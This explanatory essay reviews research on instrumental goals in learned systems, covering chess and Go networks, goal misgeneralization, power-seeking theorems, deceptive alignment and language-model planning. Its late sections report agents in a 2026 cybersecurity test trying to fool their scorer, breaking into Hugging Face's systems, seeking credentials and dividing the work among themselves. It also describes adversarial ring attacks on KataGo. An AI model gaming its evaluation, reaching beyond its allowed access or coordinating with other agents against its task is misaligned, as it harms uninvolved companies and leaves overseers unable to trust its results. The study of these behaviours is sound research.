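Steering worked best at the second-to-last layer, when it made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. With α = −0.5, the network's success on 10,000 general puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.5%. It solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved. It also recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, which had not been used to choose the setting. Steering in random directions, as a control, helped much less.

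These results support the explanation in terms of caution, but a simpler explanation is that steering pushes the network towards bold moves in general. The solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, so anything that pushes the network towards such moves will solve many of them. When this was tested, concepts more closely tied to such moves did steer somewhat better, but three of the four safety concepts steered better than that tie would predict. However, steering also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than uncover solutions the network already had. Some of the 71.7% may therefore come from a general push towards bold moves.

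The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how the network implements its preference for safety. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the steering experiments on only one. They used Stockfish's scores as a proxy for what the network treats as safe, and their measure looks only one move ahead.

### A preference in the network and a means for the engine

The researchers ran the training search on every forgotten puzzle to check whether the network plays safe because the search it learned to imitate preferred quiet moves in these positions. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, and that move came first in 99.4% of the puzzles. These positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, the network would have learned to play the sacrifice.

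The full engine, which searches with the same network, soon recovers the lost solutions. The table shows how often it plays the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles, using either the normal policy or the policy that the lens reads from the second-to-last layer.

| Search limit, in positions | Normal policy | Second-to-last layer's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
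| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The 0% is true by definition, since a forgotten puzzle is one that the network alone gets wrong. The rest of that column shows that caution delays the sacrifice but doesn't prevent it. Once the search has examined the positions that follow the sacrifice, the engine chooses its move by the estimated result. Safe play is therefore a means that the engine as a whole gives up when something else wins, whereas the policy network alone has a standing preference for it, even when that means missing a forced checkmate.

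In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value head rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the network fails to use information it has already computed, because the comparison requires evaluating both new positions, which policy play doesn't allow. When the network chooses a move, it has only some information about the later moves.

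The caution may also improve the network's chances of winning. The last layer, which drops most of these solutions, adds about 600 rating points to the network's play. The second-to-last layer has the right first move in only 76.7% of the puzzles that the full network solves. If most tempting sacrifices fail, a network that processes each position only once may win more games by avoiding them all. If so, safe play still serves winning, but the network acquired it in training and can't reassess it in a particular game. It resembles the repairer in Cummins's example, who follows the rule of checking the plug even when the whole street has lost power.

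### Agents that gather keys they cannot use

A trained system can also keep pursuing a means in a new environment where that means is no longer useful. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The system remains competent but pursues a target that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

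In one experiment, an agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up a key by walking over it and opens a chest by reaching it with a key, which uses up the key. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for the keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then tested the agents with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although only half the keys could be used. Sometimes an agent left the remaining chests unopened and spent the rest of its time trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

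An agent that collected keys only to open chests would have stopped once it had one for every chest. Training could hardly teach this, because collecting keys for their own sake almost always looked the same as collecting them to open chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two goals in a similar maze, one that rewards only opening chests and one that also rewards collecting keys. With three keys and ten chests, both goals lead the agent to collect the keys and open as many chests as it can, but with ten keys and three chests, the second goal leads it to take long detours for keys it will never need.

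Langosco and colleagues describe the agents' objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, which would make keys close to a terminal goal. But a habit of walking towards any visible key fits the same behavior, and it better fits the agent's attempts to reach the displayed keys, which it already owned. The paper's formal definition of goal misgeneralization could in principle be used to decide between these descriptions, since it applies Orseau and colleagues' comparison and requires that a goal explain the behavior better than a mechanical rule does. The researchers made that calculation only for a simple grid, where it correctly classified an agent heading for the wrong square as goal-directed.

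The keys are also a milder test than a chess position where going after a queen loses the game, because collecting spare keys mostly wastes time. An agent that has never encountered more keys than chests may also not have learned to compare the two numbers.

Another of their experiments shows a split between policy and value like the one in Leela. The researchers trained agents to reach a coin that always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end of a level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ran past it to the end. The value estimate was highest near the end of the level, and the coin made no clear difference to it. The researchers then let agents pass through the end wall. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agents ran through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases. The policy had learned to move right, even when that took the agents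 away from where the value estimate was highest.

In Leela's forgotten puzzles, by contrast, the value head nearly always rates the better of the two moves higher, which is why searching helps Leela. A search guided by the other system's value estimates would only have led the agent to the wall.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents did far better when the coin's position was random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. A few cases in which the usual means doesn't achieve the end can therefore be enough to teach an agent the difference between the two, at least in a simple game.

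### A Go program that misjudges circular groups

KataGo has lost games for nearly the opposite reason. It went on playing for the win, but it badly misjudged the position.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but had no access to its parameters. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After the researchers blocked that method, a new attacker learned a better one. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that loops around one of the attacker's own groups and connects back to itself, then captures the whole ring.

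This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 search simulations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. Even with ten million simulations per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker itself loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

For most of each game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate drops sharply only near the end, often just one move before the ring is captured, so it gives KataGo no reason to rescue the ring while there is still time. KataGo's moves would make sense if the ring were safe, so its losses are poor evidence that it had stopped pursuing the win.

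People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it from the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes the strategy as simple enough to teach. In Scientific American, Wu, who created KataGo, acknowledges that such programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

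### What KataGo may have been counting

Wu proposed an explanation in the discussion of the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of KataGo's network, like AlphaZero's, mostly passes information between neighboring points. A natural way to count a group's liberties, the empty points next to it, is to pass running totals from stone to stone. If a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a count of three from its eastern neighbor, it passes a count of four to the west.

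This works for a line of stones or a group with branches. In a ring, the message can travel back to where it started, and the network then counts the same liberties again. It could count twelve liberties, then eighteen, for a ring that has six, and would rate the ring as safe.

Wu was more than 70% confident that this is the main reason. He found that editing the board to break the ring removes the misjudgement, even if the group inside remains surrounded. He also estimated that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training did little to favour a more complicated method that counts correctly. Wang and colleagues found further evidence inside the network, where a few sets of numbers at one layer change sharply when a single stone is altered to break the ring. Training KataGo against the attack changed those numbers in a similar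 way. This suggests where the mistake happens but doesn't show that the network is counting liberties there.

KataGo's input already marks stones with one, two or three liberties, so the network receives the correct count when a ring is close to capture. Yet it often detects the danger only at the last moment, which fits the explanation less well. The network may be making a wider mistake about whether the group is safe, which depends only partly on the number of liberties.

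The network's design doesn't seem to be the cause either. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program with a transformer, which lets information pass directly between distant points on the board. The program reached the level of top human players, but an attacker using rings beat it in 78% of games. The rarity of such rings in self-play is therefore the more likely part of Wu's explanation.

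### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings as a defence against the attack, and they later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, although KataGo was using only 32 simulations per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move.

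Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the second, they trained the attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The third was the transformer. All the attackers in the table used rings.

| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
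| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

*Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's own summary, reports that the defences increased the computation needed to find a new attack. A separate attacker trained against the nine-round defender won 81% of games when that defender used 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

However, none of the defences was complete, and the new attacks were mostly variations on the old one, with rings of a different size, in a different place, or around a different group. People find these differences slight and need no new idea to deal with them.

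### A missing concept or a faulty one

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that human amateurs learn easily. Some contributors to the forum discussion thought instead that KataGo had come close to the right concept. One argued that it had learned something that matches the true concept of liberties in almost all normal play but differs just enough for an opponent to exploit.

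Another contributor compared the correct count with a running total like the one Wu described. The correct count is neater, but it requires a program to remember which points it has already counted. The running total needs less memory, and the two give different answers so rarely that neither has much advantage in ordinary games.

The original KataGo seems better described as having a faulty concept of a living group than as having none. It judges ordinary groups extremely well, and the mistake appears when a large ring of stones closes. A program without the concept should fail much more widely.

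The later defences suggest that KataGo lacks a general concept of a ring, in addition to having what appears to be a faulty concept of when a group is alive. If training had taught it that each liberty counts only once, or whatever the correct principle is, it should have been able to handle rings of every size. Instead, it learned to handle the rings it had encountered and remained vulnerable to others. Rare shapes, like the shuffled starting positions of Chess960, help to separate a general concept from one that fits only familiar cases.

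On either description, KataGo pursued winning without the human concept, and in ordinary games it did so better than any human. But it had no protection in the rare positions where its substitute for the concept gave the wrong answer. Search could have protected it only by looking far enough ahead to see the ring captured, and even ten million simulations per move often weren't enough.

A chess program could go wrong with a queen in the same way. If its network overrated some rare kind of position, it could take the queen and lose while still playing for the win. An onlooker would see the same blunder from a program that took queens out of habit. To tell the two programs apart, researchers could check how the program rated the position after the capture and then let it search for longer. If the value estimates are sound, the search should quickly override a habit in the policy network, as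 it did with Leela's caution within a few hundred positions, but a mistaken estimate can persist through a very long search.

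## What follows for instrumental goals in learned systems

A queen helps a chess player pursue almost any goal on the board, such as winning, holding a draw, collecting pawns or surviving another fifty moves. Many researchers who worry about advanced AI expect money, computing power and staying switched on to be similarly useful to systems with very different goals.

Omohundro made an argument of this kind in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many different intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Ngo and colleagues give examples such as acquiring tools and money, getting others to cooperate, and stopping anyone from changing the system's goals. They also quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line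 "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead," which makes the point that even a robot with a very modest aim needs to survive to achieve it.

How long a system needs something, and how much of it, depends on the goal it serves. Russell's robot needs to survive only until it has fetched the coffee, and a chess program has no use for a queen once the game is over.

### A theorem about optimal behavior

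Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They considered an agent that moves between states, and asked which actions are best under most ways of assigning rewards to those states.

In a simplified example, an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, someone switches it off for good. If it goes right, it can settle in either of two rooms. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and the three end states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the best end state is on the right. With a thousand rooms on the right, the best end state would be there in 1,000 out of every 1,001 orders. This holds even if the agent has no wish to survive, because most of the end states are on the right.

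Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible rewards:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr].$$

Here *R* is a randomly chosen reward function, and *V\** is the total reward that the best policy would collect starting from *s*. γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent gets that reward just for being in *s*, and the fraction turns the total into a value per step. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a power of 1/2. The corridor leading to the two rooms has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

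The theorem about long-run behavior applies to two sets of end states when the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. Of all the ways to rearrange the rewards among the states, at least as many then favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. Under most rewards, the best policy therefore avoids the ghosts, even though most of those rewards have nothing to do with the game's score.

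The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and trained networks are rarely optimal. It predicts where agents tend to end up, but not which route they take. It also weights every arrangement of rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards with some care. Turner and colleagues conjecture from their results, but do not prove, that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Ngo and colleagues cite later work that extends the results to some suboptimal policies and to agents that learn internal goals.

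The proof doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent. A lookup table that listed the best action for every state would satisfy the theorem as well as a system that planned ahead. The theorem shows which behavior would serve most goals, but a separate argument has to show that training produces a system that behaves this way. Turner's later essay argues that trained networks need not care about reward, which shows how much that second argument still has to establish.

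### Which steps need a represented target

A system that compares consequences can seek resources without a concept of a resource. Suppose a trading program estimates its final profit after each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. It borrows money when borrowing raises the estimate and stops when it doesn't. Like the search that takes a queen only when that is the best way to win, the program needs no state that means "get more money".

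A system could also gather resources without comparing consequences. Ngo and colleagues point out that many real tasks require resources, so training could keep reinforcing the habit of acquiring them. The system might then resemble the maze agents that went on collecting keys they couldn't use. The instrumental convergence thesis doesn't describe such a system, because it is about what agents seek for the sake of something else. This matters for safety because removing the purpose the resources once served wouldn't stop the system from gathering them.

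Finding an unfamiliar means seems to require more. The rules of chess determine every legal move, so a search can try them one after another and discover a sacrifice that nobody has played. Outside games, nobody can list all the actions. A system that needed more computing time could try every message it might send, but it would do much better to start from what it lacks and work out who could supply it. That requires some state that represents the missing thing. The Sokoban networks benefit from planning in this direction when they work backward from the target squares to the boxes. Still, this makes a represented target likely rather than necessary, because a policy network that predicts promising actions well enough might lead a search to the same discovery.

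Without a representation, a target is even harder to carry into a new domain. AlphaZero's estimate *v* is defined only for board positions, so nobody could use it to evaluate a contract or a bank balance. A person who thinks of winning as beating a rival can carry that aim from chess into business. A system that represented resources as things that widen its options might recognize one it had never encountered, while a program that had only learned that an extra queen raises its estimate could not.

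Deceptive alignment, one of the main worries about advanced AI, depends on representations of this kind. A policy whose goals differ from those of its developers might behave well during training so that they will trust it, deploy it and leave its goals alone. The policy would have to predict what people will do after training ends and prefer an outcome it has never reached. A habit could hardly explain this behavior, because training never rewards what happens after deployment.

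### Whether chess is a guide

Chess programs have been stronger than any human for many years. They sacrifice pieces and set up attacks, but they have never pursued anything outside the game, such as a faster computer or a way to stop their operators from switching them off. One could reasonably conclude that a system can be extremely good at pursuing a target without pursuing anything beyond its task. *Chess bots do not have goals* predicted this of any system with narrow training.

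A more moderate argument is that systems working in the real world will adopt subgoals, but that these will probably stay close to the task. Owning a travel agency might help an assistant book a flight, for example, but the user doesn't want it to acquire one first. Developers have a commercial reason to train out the pursuit of such distant subgoals, because it makes a system less useful as well as more dangerous.

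Ngo and colleagues expect wider training to produce "broadly scoped goals", which apply to long timeframes, large scales, many kinds of task, or unfamiliar situations. Their main reason is that networks that generalize well seem to do so by learning high-level concepts, and a goal stated in terms of such a concept applies wherever the concept does. A goal with fewer restrictions may also be simpler to represent, as "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English". Finally, developers may train systems directly on long tasks such as running an organization or doing research.

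Ngo and colleagues' main example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French too. This shows that a trained behavior can spread beyond its training examples. It is much weaker evidence that a goal would spread to a longer timeframe or a different kind of action, because following an instruction in French is still the same task. They also compare such systems with people, who grow up seeking the approval of those around them and may go on to seek it from millions of strangers online. The comparison illustrates the idea but adds little support, because people and language models acquire their aims so differently.

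The two views could be tested against each other. If systems regularly used means from outside their task, especially means that training never rewarded, that would count against the view that chess shows instrumental goals stay contained. Stronger evidence against it would be a system that kept seeking money or access after finishing its task.

Ngo and colleagues are harder to refute because they take no firm stance on whether existing networks have internally represented goals. They claim only that such goals will become much more extensive. Their argument would be weaker if developers trained several generations of systems on longer and more varied tasks, and each generation still dropped its subgoals as soon as the task ended. It would also be weaker if researchers kept finding a separate trick for each task inside these systems, with no shared representation of an outcome.

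### Language models that choose a word in advance

Researchers have to guess which patterns of activity to look for in a chess network because it has no names for the things it might pursue. A language model has words for its possible targets, and when it writes rhyming verse, the target may itself be a particular word. This makes the target easier to find inside the network and to replace with another.

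In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ends the second line with "rabbit". It could write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads to it.

To find out, the researchers trained an auxiliary model that breaks the network's activity into about 30 million "features". Most features are inactive at any moment, and each tends to respond to one idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the network had written any of the second line. The researchers then suppressed these features and added one for "green" at each position in the text in turn. The ending changed only when they did this at the line break.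 In a separate test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a different word made the network end its line with that word 70% of the time.

This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because changing the represented word changed what the model wrote. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because their auxiliary model missed some plans or because Claude didn't always plan.

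One of the researchers later helped set a stricter standard for planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that a future word can be readable from a model's activity even if the model isn't planning. For example, when a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, its later outputs are easy to predict, but counting doesn't require a plan. They therefore require a representation of the target that causes the model both to produce the target later (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that prepares for it (backward planning).

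In backward planning, a model chooses earlier words as means to a later one, which is close to having an instrumental goal. Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test looks at the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because "accountant" comes next. They tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article.

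Setting features such as those for "accountant" to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five often corrected it. The effect shrank when the researchers kept all the other features fixed, so the "accountant" features seem to work partly by activating others that favor "an". In this small case, representing the target word helps the model choose the article that leads to it.

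The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme sound and strengthened those for another. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with an ordinary rhyming rate of about 60%, so there was some forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of the altered lines and found that what remained suited the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. The models had mostly retained the new sound and used it near the end of the line.

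*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) looked for the plan at the line break in four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature for a new rhyme word had an effect only at the last position before the rhyme word. When Jacopin added the feature at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the model almost always put the new word first in the line, and the rhyme did not change.

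These features might have been the wrong ones, since Jacopin selected them for their direct effect on the model's output. Another test avoided this problem by replacing all the activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The test could have detected an effect of about 1.4%, so any plan stored there had very little influence. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where Anthropic's result applies, not a refutation, which seems right given how small the models are.

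Other studies found more evidence of planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning in even the smallest models it tested, though weaker than in larger models, and reports that steering could change the planned rhyme or answer. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as planning, because steering a model towards a different rhyme doesn't show that the model prepares for the rhyme in the way Hanna and Ameisen require.

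By their standard, the evidence so far supports preparation a few words ahead in larger open models and a whole line ahead in Claude 3.5 Haiku. All of these models are much weaker than the strongest ones of 2026. Hanna and Ameisen also found that the models use different mechanisms for different tasks, which is some evidence against a general capacity to plan towards goals. They suggest that this might change with reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs, which may put more pressure on the model to plan. In ordinary language-model training, the text supplies the correct next word even after the model has chosen badly, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to continue from its own choice.

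### A subgoal that agents wrote down

Planning to write "rabbit" is very different from having a goal that lasts through hours of work. Research on goals inside language-model agents has barely begun, and the 2026 evaluation that combined behavioral tests with probes is an early attempt. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing a decision, such as refusing a request or making a suggestion, back to the features that caused it, but note that little work has done so. For now, most evidence about agents' subgoals comes from the reasoning they write before acting.

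A case from July 2026 shows how much this reasoning can contain. During a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

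Each agent's task was to break into a program using one particular weakness. For many agents this was impossible, and they began looking for a way to fool the software that scored them. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in how the scorer worked or in gaining access to it. For about 60%, this was the main motive. The investigators used an AI model to make these classifications and didn't have time to check them carefully, so the exact figures are uncertain.

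The test's instructions didn't ask the agents to learn about the scorer. The agents came up with this subgoal themselves and repeatedly wrote it in their reasoning. Some then assigned parts of the work to others, and 25 of the 100 agents joined the attack partly because of an assignment from another agent or a division of labor. The subgoal rested on the false belief that the scorer would read the record of the agents' work and reject a solution obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was using no such check. Wanting to understand a scorer still makes sense as a means to passing a test, even when the belief behind it is false.

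Some of the agents' behavior fits an instrumental goal well. One agent that directed much of the group's work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection. An instrumental goal fits less well with the behavior of agents that ran experiments that could ruin their own chances and help only the others. In their reasoning, these agents described this as helping their peers, so passing their own test can't have been the only thing they were pursuing.

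Sixty-six of the 100 agents were also classified as having a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure. The instrumental convergence thesis would predict this, since such access helps with many tasks. But OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorized message boards during training in May, so training may have reinforced some of the behavior directly. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose.

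The incident counts against the idea that a system's means will stay within its task, because the agents attacked a company that had no part in the test. The incident is weaker evidence for broadly scoped goals, because most of what the agents did served the narrow aim of getting a good score for themselves or for others taking the same test.

### What an inspection can establish

An AI system may be trying to acquire computing power even if an inspector finds nothing inside it that represents computing power. Similarly, a chess program's search can pursue the queen without any internal state that means "win the queen".

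The inspector's tools may also miss a representation that exists. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) searched small language models for places where they plan. The method needs distinct features for the thing planned, and the models had these for groups of rhyming words but not for types in computer code or for cooking terms. As the paper points out, the models may still plan when they write code or recipes, but this method can't be used to look for such plans.

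Even if the inspector finds a representation of computing power, the system may not be using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested three families of language models and could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all three. The signal was stronger in larger models. But when they altered the activity at the line break, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information. An inspector with only a probe would have concluded that many of these models were planning their rhymes from the line break.

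A representation may affect behavior without determining it. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, information about the winning continuation favored the right move, but a preference for safer moves outweighed it. The represented goal may also belong to someone else. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the goals of the people whose writing they imitate. A model writing a story about a thief has to keep track of what the thief wants, and someone inspecting the model could mistake the thief's goal for the model's own.

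Written reasoning is easier to read than a network's activity, but it can be incomplete. In an experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, researchers gave language models a series of questions for which the correct answer was always "A". The models began answering "A" even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that never mentioned the pattern. The agents in the Hugging Face incident stated their interest in the scorer openly, but an inspector can't count on other agents to do the same.

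An inspector therefore needs to change something and observe the system's behavior to find out whether it pursues computing power. The measures of goal-directedness can show how well this supposed goal predicts the behavior, if the tests include tasks on which extra computing power is useless or makes the result worse. If the system stops requesting it on those tasks, it was probably seeking computing power as a means. If it keeps requesting it even though it could detect that the extra power wouldn't help, it may have a habit or a separate goal. If the inspector has found a representation, suppressing it on the same tasks would show whether the requests depend on it.
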